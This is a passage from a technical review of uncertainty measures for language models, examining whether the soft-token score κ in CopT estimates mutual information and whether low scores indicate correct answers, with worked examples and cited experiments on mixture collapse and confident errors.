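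The classifier gave a prediction only when it was confident enough to agree with the model about 90% of the time on held-out data. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation as usual. Across 27 classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Similar classifiers predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They were confident on 15% to 83% of prompts, depending on the dataset, and matched the model's behaviour on over 90% of those. Predictions were somewhat worse for longer outputs, and the classifiers could not predict whether an answer would be correct.

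A sceptic could say that the question often reveals the answer, so any capable model could make the same predictions. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* For ten maths problems, they resampled Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning from each token to estimate the distribution of its final answers. They then compared a linear probe that predicted this distribution from Llama's own activations with one that used the activations of Gemma-2-2B reading the same reasoning.

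| Prediction based on | KL divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations (layer 8) | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations (layer 8) | 0.19 |
| The most common answer, with certainty | 0.85 |
| Equal odds for every answer | 1.53 |

Gemma's activations did much better than either simple guess, so most of the information was available from the text. Llama's activations did better still, which suggests that they contain information about its future answers that another model cannot readily get from the text. However, Gemma is the smaller model, which may explain part of the difference. The test positions came from the same passages as the training positions, so the probes may also have benefited from similar neighbouring tokens.

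Zur and colleagues also tried to push Llama towards a chosen answer by adding a vector to its activations. In a problem about the profit on a book, this worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", then almost stopped working. Across positions, success correlated with the probability the model already gave the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.57).

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured mutual information directly. They compressed all of a model's activations over a prompt into one of a limited number of codes, did the same for the final activation behind each later token, and counted how often the codes occurred together. In a model trained on an artificial grammar, the prompt code shared only about a fifth as much information with the state ten tokens later as with the next one. In models trained to find paths through small networks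 of nodes, the shared information did not decline in this way. On short paths, the prompt code shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal.

Each path problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model gave one correct route, its prompt code still shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. For longer paths, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. All three routes were in the prompt, so the difference is not just memory of the input. The model had distinguished the correct route it left out from the decoy. The absolute amounts of information depend on the number of codes, so only the comparisons are very informative.

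These studies compare different prompts or points in a text, so they do not show that a model facing one prompt has already chosen between hidden alternatives. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns against this inference. If a model is told to think of a number and later answers "7", it may have settled on 7 only when asked for the number. The text so far fixes a transformer's activations, so a latent state S can affect later tokens only if it meets one of two conditions. Either its alternatives differ somewhere in the earlier text, like the first bit of a triple, or they are possibilities that a single activation vector represents together, like a belief state.

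### Choosing which output to measure

Defenders of mutual information can keep the formula and replace the next token with whatever output they care about, without going back to measuring all of H(S). Active learning researchers made this change after finding a similar problem with BALD, the mutual information between a model's parameters and a label.

BALD scores can be high for information about the parameters that has no bearing on the predictions anyone needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone modelling an unknown curve who only needs to know it between 0 and 1. If she measures the curve at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M², then as M grows, BALD goes to infinity because each distant measurement reveals something new about the curve, but the information about the part she needs goes to zero.

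Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain:

EPIG(x) = E_{x\*}[I(y; y\* | x, x\*)]

Here y is the label of a candidate input x, and y\* is the label of an input x\* drawn at random from the inputs that matter. EPIG led to better predictions than BALD on a range of datasets, especially when many of the candidates were irrelevant. BALD's accuracy fell as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool contained more obscure inputs for it to select.

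For a language model, the equivalent is I(S;Y), where Y may be the final answer, the result of running a program the model wrote, or its reply to a later question. The proof of the theorem behind κ still works, because it never uses the fact that A is a single token. The result depends heavily on Y, however. For the random-random-XOR process, with S as the first bit:

| Output of interest, Y | I(S;Y), bits |
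|---|---|
| Second bit | 0 |
| Third bit | 0 |
| Whether the second and third bits differ | 1 |
| Second and third bits together | 1 |

The second row weakens the XOR argument against I(S;A). Someone who cares only about the third bit gains nothing from knowing the first, because the second is still random and leaves the third equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first bit matters only to someone who cares about the two later bits together, or who will see the second before predicting the third.

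Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, chose the final verdict as their output. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it write several lines before answering yes or no. At each token, they calculated the probability the model would give each verdict if it had to answer immediately. In the main tests, the preference settled on the eventual verdict an average of 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared. In between, the next token might be an ordinary word of the working, and its entropy would be little help in predicting the verdict. The preference settled early for some wrong verdicts too. The method needs only output probabilities, so studying output beyond the next token doesn't always require access to activations.

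It requires a list of possible answers, though, and people often do not know in advance what they will ask next. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares internal states by their responses to a range of follow-up tasks, such as checking a result or reversing a relation. The paper calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two states' responses to each task, then averages over tasks. When the two states are equally likely, this is the average of I(S;Y) over the tasks, much as EPIG averages over target inputs.

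Ma and colleagues used the measure to test how well compact codes preserve a model's state. Describing the later responses took 0.22 to 0.29 nats less with a single code for all tasks than with the best alternative, which suggests that several tasks draw on the same internal information. But the average divergence between the original and reconstructed states was about 0.33 to 0.35, out of a maximum of 1 bit (0.69 nats), so the codes lost much of what affects later responses.

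CopT's average over a draft falls between these options. If the mixture assumption holds, a draft of three bits from the XOR process has log-ratios of 0, 0 and 1 bit, so κ is 0.33 bits. If the draft stops after the second bit, κ is zero. In the example with separators, only the last token contributes, so the average shrinks as the block gets longer. With a threshold of 0.3 nats, CopT would accept any such draft of three tokens or more. Scoring only the final digit, as in CopT's variant for boxed answers, would give a κ of 0.69 nats, and CopT would send the draft back.

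Neither version can measure a difference that appears only after the draft. Suppose a model solving an equation is equally likely to begin its draft with "Factoring" or "Guessing", and always continues with "gives 3". κ is then zero. The user then asks whether there is another solution, and the model says yes with 90% probability after "Factoring" but only 10% after "Guessing". The first word of the draft carries 0.53 bits of information about this reply. To include that information, CopT would have to generate likely follow-up questions and score the replies, which would use some of the computation it is meant to save.

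## Whether models treat a blended input as a mixture of states

The expected value of κ equals I(S;A) only if a model that reads soft tokens outputs the weighted average of the predictions it would make from each state separately. Shi and colleagues assume this and report no test of it. Other researchers have fed blended inputs to language models and found that the output of off-the-shelf models mostly follows one component of the blend.

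### A linear approximation

The idea behind the assumption appeared a year before CopT, in the Soft Thinking method of Zhang and colleagues. They start from an exact formula. The probability that a model gives answer y to question x is a sum over every possible first reasoning token t:

p(y|x) = Σ_t p(t|x) p(y|x, t)

Expanding every later token in the same way would require an exponential number of runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the average of the outputs with the output for the average input:

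Σ_t p(t|x) p(y|x, t) ≈ p(y|x, Σ_t p(t|x) t)

On the right, each token t is a list with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so the sum is the list of next-token probabilities. The embedding matrix turns this list into a soft token. The method repeats this step for each later token, using the soft tokens it has already produced. If y is the next token and the possible values of t are the states, the mixture assumption is the same formula with an equals sign.

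Zhang and colleagues justify the step as a linear approximation around the average input. For small changes, the output moves roughly in proportion to the input, so the deviations of the individual tokens from the average cancel out. But the changes here are large, because each real token sits at a corner of the space of blends and a 60/40 blend is far from both corners. Zhang and colleagues give no bound on the error. The approximation is accurate if the output changes almost linearly between the corners. It is also accurate if one token has almost all the probability, because the output for the blend and the average of the tokens' separate outputs are then both close to the prediction from that token.

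### Soft tokens that are nearly pure

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared soft tokens with the single tokens that went into them, using QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and nearly a million reasoning steps from AIME problems. They ran the model on the soft token, on its most probable token alone and on its second most probable token alone, then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting predictions. The divergence between the soft-token and top-token predictions clustered around zero, while the divergence between the soft-token and second-token predictions was often close to the maximum.

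In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found much the same inside the network. At every fiftieth step of QwQ-32B's reasoning on 500 competition maths problems, they replaced one soft token with its most probable token and compared the activations with and without the replacement. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. They also converted the activations at several layers into token probabilities with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix before the final layer. The KL divergence between the two runs' probabilities was about 0.0001 in the middle layers and never much above 0.1.

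These results are weaker evidence against the mixture assumption than they appear, because most of the soft tokens were barely mixed. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report that the weights in QwQ-32B's soft tokens had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, which is the entropy of a 96/4 split between two tokens. Even if a model obeyed the mixture assumption perfectly and the two tokens led to completely different predictions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the blend's prediction and the top token's would be only 0.02 bits, out of a maximum of 1. One would therefore expect the results to cluster around zero whether or not the assumption holds.

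The entropy also varied widely around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.34 nats. Wu and colleagues note that some soft tokens led to predictions unlike those of their top token. Many of the more evenly mixed tokens involve trivial choices, such as "(" or "{", but the rest include points where a model might take one of several routes. κ depends mainly on such points, so tests with balanced blends matter most for it.

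### Balanced blends

Wu and colleagues picked steps where the two leading tokens led to very different predictions, and set their weights by hand to 60% and 40%. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the ten most probable tokens for the blended input, then counted how many of the top five predictions for each token alone appeared in that list. The overlap with both top-five lists rose over the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the 60% token's list rose to 100%, while the overlap with the other list fell. If the output were a 60/40 mixture, the 40% token's top predictions should normally have stayed in the top ten.

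Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blended randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions and fed them to Pythia-1B, a small open model. If the model treated the blend as a mixture, the entropy of its output could not be lower than the average entropy of its predictions for the separate tokens, and it should tend to rise as more unrelated tokens are added. But the entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were in the blend. In a copy of the network with random weights, it stayed near its maximum. The final entropy fell gradually across checkpoints saved during Pythia's training, so training appears to cause the drop.

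The clearest demonstration is in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026). Backour blended three words for things with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, into a vector that was 50% the first word and 25% each of the others. He put the vector into a question asking what colour the thing was. A model that treated the blend as a mixture would give "red" a probability of about 50%. The actual probability averaged 99.5% across six sets of words and ten wordings of the question. When he tried 325 proportions, two models put nearly all the probability on one colour for most of them, and the answer switched between colours at narrow boundaries.

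Backour then measured how well activations preserve a blend of two words. Let h(w) be the activation vector when the first word has weight w, so that h(1) and h(0) are the vectors for the separate words. The recovered weight is how far h(w) lies along the line from h(0) to h(1):

α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

His preservation score is 1 if the recovered weight always equals w, and 0 if it jumps from 0 to 1 at a weight of 50%. He used 1,000 questions about properties such as size, speed and temperature, and compared each trained model with five untrained networks of the same design. At the final layer, the scores were:

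| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Larger models preserve blends less well in both families. Untrained networks also score below 1 and do worse as they grow, so part of the loss comes from the architecture. Training adds more loss than the architecture does in the larger Qwen models, but slightly less in the two larger Gemma models. The distortion builds up with depth. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score was 0.820 after the first layer, higher than in the untrained networks, but fell to 0.507 a quarter of the way through the network.

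Shi and colleagues also used one of these models, Qwen3.5-2B, for CopT. Their largest gains came from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that Backour did not test. If the trend with size extends to that model, CopT worked best in a model especially unlikely to satisfy the assumption behind its theorem. But the model activates only a small part of its network for each token, so its total size may be a poor guide to whether it satisfies the assumption.

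These experiments put a single blended word into an otherwise ordinary question. CopT replaces the whole draft with soft tokens, and nobody has measured how well models preserve blends there. The surrounding text could help a model keep the alternatives apart or make the collapse worse.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Backour also shows that a network could preserve the blend perfectly up to its last layer and still violate the mixture assumption. Suppose the final activation for a blend of A and B is exactly the weighted average of the final activations for A and B. The output matrix is linear, so the scores it gives to the tokens are weighted averages too:

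z(w) = w z_A + (1 − w) z_B

The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score. Exponentials turn sums into products, so the resulting probabilities are proportional to:

q_A(y)^w q_B(y)^(1−w)

This is a weighted geometric average, whereas P-bar is an arithmetic one. A token with a high arithmetic average needs strong support from only one state, but a token with a high geometric average needs some support from all of them. The difference can reverse the order of the tokens, as in this example with two equally likely methods:

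| Token | Method A | Method B | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 89% | 1% | 45% | 32.7% |
| "8" | 10% | 10% | 10% | 34.6% |
| "9" | 1% | 89% | 45% | 32.7% |

Neither method gives "8" more than a 10% chance, but it is the most probable token in the geometric average because each of the other two tokens has almost no probability under one of the methods.

The preservation score therefore doesn't directly test the mixture assumption. Suppose a model gives answer A 99% probability for the first word and answer B 99% for the second, and the input is a blend of 80% the first word and 20% the second. Averaging the two output distributions gives A 79%, but a network whose scores are linear in the input gives it 94%. For the model to output 79%, its log-odds would have to move only 65% of the way from their value for the second word to their value for the first,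 rather than 80%. Trained models depart from linearity in the opposite direction, moving almost all the way to the more heavily weighted word.

Geometric averaging also doesn't easily explain the colour experiment. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, linear scores would produce 99.5% "red" only if each word alone made its own colour about 25 billion times as likely as each of the others. Most of the collapse therefore probably happens earlier in the network.

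When a model generates text from soft tokens, as in Soft Thinking, each blended prediction supplies the weights for the next blend, so distortions can accumulate. Backour derives a rule for two competing tokens. Let u be the weight of the first token minus the weight of the second, and let L be half the difference between the log-odds that the two branches give to the first token. If neither token has a general advantage, linear scores lead to:

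u_next = tanh(L u / 2)

Any small lead grows towards a fixed size if L is above 2 and shrinks to zero if L is below 2. If each of the two branches gives its own token 90%, L is 2.2, and any blend that favours the first token, whether 60/40 or 95/5, ends up at 75/25. With L at 8, the favoured token ends up with more than 99.9%, so the original proportions are lost in both cases. Backour measured L along 50-step continuations in two models and found it mostly above 2.

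CopT avoids this feedback because it computes its soft tokens while the model writes an ordinary draft. It still requires the output to be an arithmetic average in the single run that scores the draft.

### What a failed assumption does to the score

When the soft-token run outputs some distribution Q instead of P-bar, the identity derived earlier gives the expected score at one position:

E[κ] = I(S;A) + D(P-bar‖Q)

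The second term is the mismatch between the mixture and the actual output. Nobody has measured it for CopT, so the figures below are deduced from the identity.

In the geometric example, I(S;A) is 0.82 bits and the misfit adds 0.24 bits. The misfit adds only 0.01 bits when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the states give "7" probabilities of 90% and 10%, because the geometric average then gives "7" a probability of 79%, close to the mixture's 74%. But if one state gives zero probability to a token that another state sometimes produces, the geometric average does too, and the expected score is infinite.

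In the same two-state example, S₁ has a weight of 0.8 and gives "7" a 90% probability and "9" a 10% probability, while S₂ has a weight of 0.2 and reverses those probabilities. P-bar gives "7" a 74% probability. If the output collapses completely to the likelier state, the model with soft tokens instead gives "7" a 90% probability, as S₁ does.

| Average score, in bits | Mixture assumption holds | Complete collapse to S₁ |
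|---|---|---|
| Drafts from S₁ | 0.116 | 0 |
| Drafts from S₂ | 1.324 | 2.536 |
| All drafts | 0.358 | 0.507 |

I(S;A) is 0.358 bits in both columns, so the misfit inflates the estimate by 0.149 bits, or about 42%. Individual scores change more. A draft from S₁ scores exactly zero whichever token it emits, because both runs give that token the same probability. A draft from S₂ scores 3.17 bits if it emits "9" and −3.17 if it emits "7", so the score now detects drafts that leave the most likely path.

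This matters most when the states are nearly tied. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, drafts from the two states average 0.44 and 0.63 bits under the mixture assumption, which reflects real doubt in both cases. After a complete collapse, they average 0 and 2.54 bits. More than half of the drafts would then appear to have no uncertainty, although the model was almost as likely to take the other path, where it would probably have given the other answer.

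If Wu and colleagues are right that the top token dominates, the soft-token run is in effect a run on the draft with each token replaced by the model's most probable one. A draft that always used the most probable token would then score zero, even if other tokens were almost as probable. CopT samples its drafts, so the score would come from the places where the sampled token was not the most probable one.

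Data that CopT already collects could reveal some failures of the mixture assumption. If the assumption holds, the log-ratio at a draft's second token cannot exceed the negative logarithm of the first token's probability. For a first token with a probability of 20%, the limit is 2.32 bits, so a log-ratio of 3.17 bits, as above, would exceed it. A log-ratio below the limit would not show that the assumption held.

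### Soft tokens along a single draft

CopT would have a problem from the third token on even if models handled every blend perfectly, because its soft tokens depend on the draft the model happened to write.

Suppose a model is evenly split between "New York" and "Los Angeles", always adds the state, and happens to write "New York, NY". The first soft token is half "New" and half "Los". The second is almost pure "York", because the model has already written "New" when it predicts the second word. The scoring run takes these soft tokens as input. If the model treats each position as a separate mixture, it averages its predictions for "New York" and "Los York", and the average doesn't include "Los Angeles".

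The soft tokens in Soft Thinking lose the connection in a different way. The second prediction follows the blend of "New" and "Los", so if the mixture assumption holds, the second soft token is half "York" and half "Angeles". Reading the positions separately then gives four names with equal weights, two of which are not real cities. Neither method can represent that "New" goes with "York" and "Los" with "Angeles", because averaging each position separately does not record which words occur together.

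This can make the score too low. In the CopT example, "York" reveals which city the draft named. If the model then gives "NY" nearly 100% probability in both runs, the log-ratio at "NY" is about zero. The same happens with "CA" when the draft says "Los Angeles". Yet if S is the choice of city, I(S;A) at the state abbreviation is one bit. This does not contradict the identity, which requires the same Q for every value of S, because here Q depends on the draft. The earlier guarantee that a failed mixture assumption can only raise the expected score can therefore be relied on at the second token, but not at later ones.

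### Models trained to use blends

The collapse is not inevitable. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied Coconut, a training method in which a model feeds its final activations back as inputs instead of writing out reasoning steps. The task was to follow chains of made-up statements, such as "Every dax is a wug", to one of two conclusions. In models that were already pretrained before Coconut training, removing the fed-back activations reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the models were not using them. In a two-layer network trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task, removing them cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. This network's intermediate steps gave most weight to the correct next item but kept substantial weight on its neighbours, which suggests the network was holding several alternatives at once.

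In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) got better results from pretrained models by training them on blends of token embeddings, the kind of vector CopT uses. A seven-billion-parameter model reached 79.8% on Math500 with an average of 759 reasoning steps, compared with 73.8% and 2,766 tokens for a version trained on ordinary written reasoning. Accuracy was 67.8% with raw activations instead of embedding blends.

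Deng and colleagues tested whether the blends contained real alternatives by writing several different solutions to each school maths problem in a set and checking how much probability the blends gave to each solution. On average, the probability was spread over the equivalent of three to four solutions, and the second most likely solution had more than 60% of the probability of the first. This is good evidence that trained blends can hold several routes, but it does not show that the next output is the weighted average of the outputs for those routes, which I(S;A) requires. The blends also combine successive tokens of a single solution, because the training compresses several written tokens into each blend, so their weights need not be probabilities of competing states.

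In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model appears to keep two answers open depends on how its state is read. For yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no", they measured the support for the less favoured answer at each of six continuous reasoning steps. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, one dominated from the start. When they instead inserted the activations into a separate prompt and read the next-token probabilities, both answers kept considerable support until the last step. The models were trained with Coconut or a similar method, so the result may not apply to soft tokens in models without such training.

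The first reading is more relevant to κ, because κ also depends on the probabilities the model gives to fixed tokens in its normal output. An alternative that remains in the activations without affecting those probabilities does not help satisfy the mixture assumption.

In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) compute soft tokens almost exactly as CopT does, in one pass along a fixed text. They mix each soft token in random proportions with the embedding of the correct token and train the model to predict the text that follows. For Gemma2-2B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.7% to 49.3%. But the training probably does not teach the model to average over alternatives, because the correct token has some extra weight in nearly every blend and the model can reduce its errors by learning to identify it.

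Training on soft tokens with nothing mixed in would come closer to what CopT needs. The last soft token then contains no information about which word actually came next in the text, so the model's best prediction is an average over the possible words. Fahes and colleagues tried this and got lower accuracy than with random proportions. Even after their preferred training, the model usually answered questions best with ordinary tokens as inputs.

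### A score that is useful without being mutual information

Blended inputs can help a model even if it does not treat them as mixtures. *Stream of Belief* (Yao, Dong and Du, 2026) has four copies of a frozen model exchange blocks of 384 soft tokens before voting on an answer. With Qwen3-8B, this scored 77.2% on Math500, compared with 65.6% for the best other method that exchanged continuous vectors and 86.4% for copies that debated in ordinary text. The copies could still pass on a good deal of information if each soft token acted mainly as its top token, so the gain over the other continuous method is not evidence that the model treats blended inputs as mixtures.

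The size of that gain is also uncertain because the baselines vary so much. Yao and colleagues report 23.2% on Math500 for Soft Thinking with Qwen3-8B in one comparison and 57.2% in another. On GSM8K they report 5.5%, whereas Shi and colleagues got 95.38% with a model of the same name and size. Part of the gap is probably because Yao and colleagues turned off the model's thinking mode.

κ could be useful in a similar way. If all states give the same next-token distribution, a complete collapse to one of them changes nothing, and κ is still zero. The most attractive property of I(S;A), that it ignores harmless uncertainty, therefore survives this kind of failure. It does not survive if soft tokens push the model towards a prediction that none of the states would make.

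A threshold on κ can also flag the same drafts when the κ values are wrong. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a threshold of 1 bit per token flags only drafts that come from S₂ and emit "9", both under the mixture assumption (where they score 1.79 bits) and after a complete collapse (3.17 bits). If drafts that leave the model's preferred path are wrong more often than others, κ would detect errors on GSM8K even if it mostly measured that departure.

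Replacing every soft token with its most probable token and recomputing κ would test this explanation. If the scores barely change, the blends contribute almost nothing to them, and CopT could use the most probable tokens instead.

No published work appears to compare κ with exactly computed mutual information. The calculation takes little compute at the second token. One ordinary run for each plausible first token gives the state-conditioned distributions, and one run with the soft token gives Q. Wu and colleagues ran their model on soft tokens and on the two leading tokens separately. They compared the soft-token output with each token's prediction, but not with the weighted average of the two predictions, which is the comparison needed to test the mixture assumption.

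## Whether a low score means a reliable answer

Even if κ matched I(S;A) perfectly, a low score would show only that the model's possible states lead to similar next-token distributions. Users usually want to know whether the answer is right, and may also take a low score as a sign that the model is confident. Agreement between states, confidence and correctness often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

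### Agreement, confidence and truth

Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. It is in one of two equally likely states, and each city name is a single token.

| What the two states give | I(S;A), bits | H(A), bits | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" with 99% and "Sydney" with 1%, in both | 0 | 0.08 | 99% |
| "Sydney" with 99% and "Canberra" with 1%, in both | 0 | 0.08 | 1% |
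| Each city with 50%, in both | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| "Sydney" for certain in one, "Canberra" for certain in the other | 1 | 1 | 50% |

I(S;A) is zero in the first three rows, but the answer is reliable only in the first. Entropy identifies the third row (the coin-flip case from the section on output entropy) as unreliable, but not the second. Swapping the two city names turns the first row into the second without changing either measure, because both depend only on the probabilities, not on which token has which probability.

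Any other measure of disagreement, including reverse mutual information and the pairwise divergence, is also zero when the states agree, even if the answer they share is wrong.

Such shared errors limit how well disagreement can detect mistakes. Suppose they make up a fraction x of all wrong answers. A shared error has I(S;A) = 0, and I(S;A) is never negative, so a shared error can at best tie with a right answer. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it cannot exceed 1 − x/2. If 40% of errors are shared, the limit is 0.8, even if every other error scores higher than every right answer.

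Agreement can still be good evidence when shared errors are rare. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) had a 2.6-billion-parameter model answer each of a set of logic questions four times. Of the 1,855 answers that matched every other usable answer to the same question, only 36 were wrong, so these answers were right 98% of the time. Agreement is much weaker evidence on questions about obscure facts.

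### Confident errors

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions a model could answer. They kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put a short passage before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model now answered wrongly. For each measure of certainty, they chose the threshold that best separated these wrong answers from right ones.

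Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold for high certainty. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The measures of certainty were the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. "High certainty" overstates some of these cases, because the probability threshold for the base Mistral model was only 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, however, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9.

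Some of these errors recurred under a different prompt, so they were not just noise. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that followed the child's request with those that followed a story about two students taking a test. For Llama on one dataset, the two sets overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors.

I(S;A) can miss errors that depend on a question's wording because it is calculated for a fixed prompt. The model may answer correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, yet for each wording its possible latent states may all lead to the same answer, which makes I(S;A) low. If S were instead the wording, and two equally likely wordings led with certainty to different answers, I(S;A) would be one bit.

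Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used a stricter definition of confidence, an average token probability of at least 95% (a geometric mean). They gave factual questions to five models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. Their counts show how many of the near-certain answers were wrong:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
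|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 of 2,475 (3.9%) | 1,366 of 5,499 (24.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 of 1,935 (2.6%) | 1,768 of 6,908 (25.6%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 of 1,444 (2.6%) | 596 of 5,592 (10.7%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 of 1,746 (3.2%) | 560 of 5,326 (10.5%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 of 2,831 (3.7%) | 2,061 of 8,788 (23.5%) |

The post-trained models also made more errors overall, but that rise is far too small to explain the increase in confident errors. Mistral-7B's error rate, for example, rose from 48% to 58%, while its confident errors increased 14-fold. The exact figures are less certain than the direction of the change, because elsewhere the paper gives 924 confident errors for the post-trained Qwen3-8B, not 1,768.

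Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the post-trained models repeated the same wrong name every time. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51, close to chance, afterwards.

CopT's main experiments used Qwen3-8B, and κ would probably miss most errors of this kind. If each token in a draft has a probability of at least 95%, the soft tokens barely differ from the draft's own tokens, so the two runs give nearly the same probabilities. Under the mixture assumption, if the first token has a probability of 95%, the log-ratio at the second token is at most 0.05 nats, well below the acceptance threshold of 0.3 that Shi and colleagues used on one benchmark.

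Newer models make confident errors too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that confidence was often high even when the answer was wrong. For DeepSeek at low reasoning effort, right and wrong answers had nearly the same average confidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined models that judge whether a text contains a hallucination. Most of the specialised judges made 10–30% of their errors with a confidence of at least 0.9, and two GPT-6 models were even more overconfident.

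*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to say "I don't know" may do so with as little entropy as when it states a correct fact. The refusal is honest, but a system that accepts low-scoring responses would treat it as a finished answer.

### Errors that larger models still share

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared errors become rarer as models grow, using nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors could not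 be detected from disagreement among the samples.

Some shared errors come from the question itself. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gave models questions that depended on a definition the prompt left out. If a model reads the term in its usual sense every time, its answers will agree and be wrong. On 456 such questions, disagreement across ten samples detected DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of only 0.616, and the model's stated confidence did no better, at 0.617. For another system, Jev, confidence also predicted errors poorly without the definition, but predicted them well once the prompt included it. But adding the definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement may not come from better-judged confidence.

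Whether an error is shared across values of S depends on what S represents. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. On such an error, I(S;A) can be zero if S is the route that sampling selected within Qwen, but it is one bit if S is an even choice between the two models and each is certain of a different answer. A second model can therefore expose many errors that resampling the first would never reveal.

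### Answers a model can recognise but rarely gives

A model may contain the right answer even when every sample is wrong. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compares the knowledge a model shows in its outputs with the knowledge that can be found inside it. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), the method measures how often a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. In extreme cases, the model ranked a correct answer first but did not produce it even after extensive sampling.

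I(S;A) barely reflects knowledge that the model rarely uses. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It has a 0.1% chance of entering a state that always gives "Canberra", and otherwise it always says "Sydney". I(S;A) is then only 0.011 bits, and there is a 98.5% chance that 15 samples would all say "Sydney". The model therefore looks almost certain by any measure based on its output.

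*On the Tip of the Tongue* tries to bring out this knowledge by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model complete it. It compares the results with those from incorrect first tokens that are about as probable, to check that a correct completion isn't just the effect of being given any first token. The method doesn't need access to activations, but someone has to know the answer to supply the cue, so it is useful for research but can't check new answers.

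Reasoning can have a similar effect without a cue. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found across 13 models that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model contains but cannot recall directly. CopT skips this thinking when a draft scores low, so it may return a confident error that the model would have corrected by thinking.

The problem may grow with model size. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that larger Qwen and Llama models more often encode the correct answer but give a different one.

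### What activations add

If the right answer is somewhere in the model, a probe on its activations might detect an error that the output hides. Tan and colleagues tested this with four models on two datasets. They measured how well each method separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied between samples. The ranges below are AUROCs across the eight combinations:

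| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two models' activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

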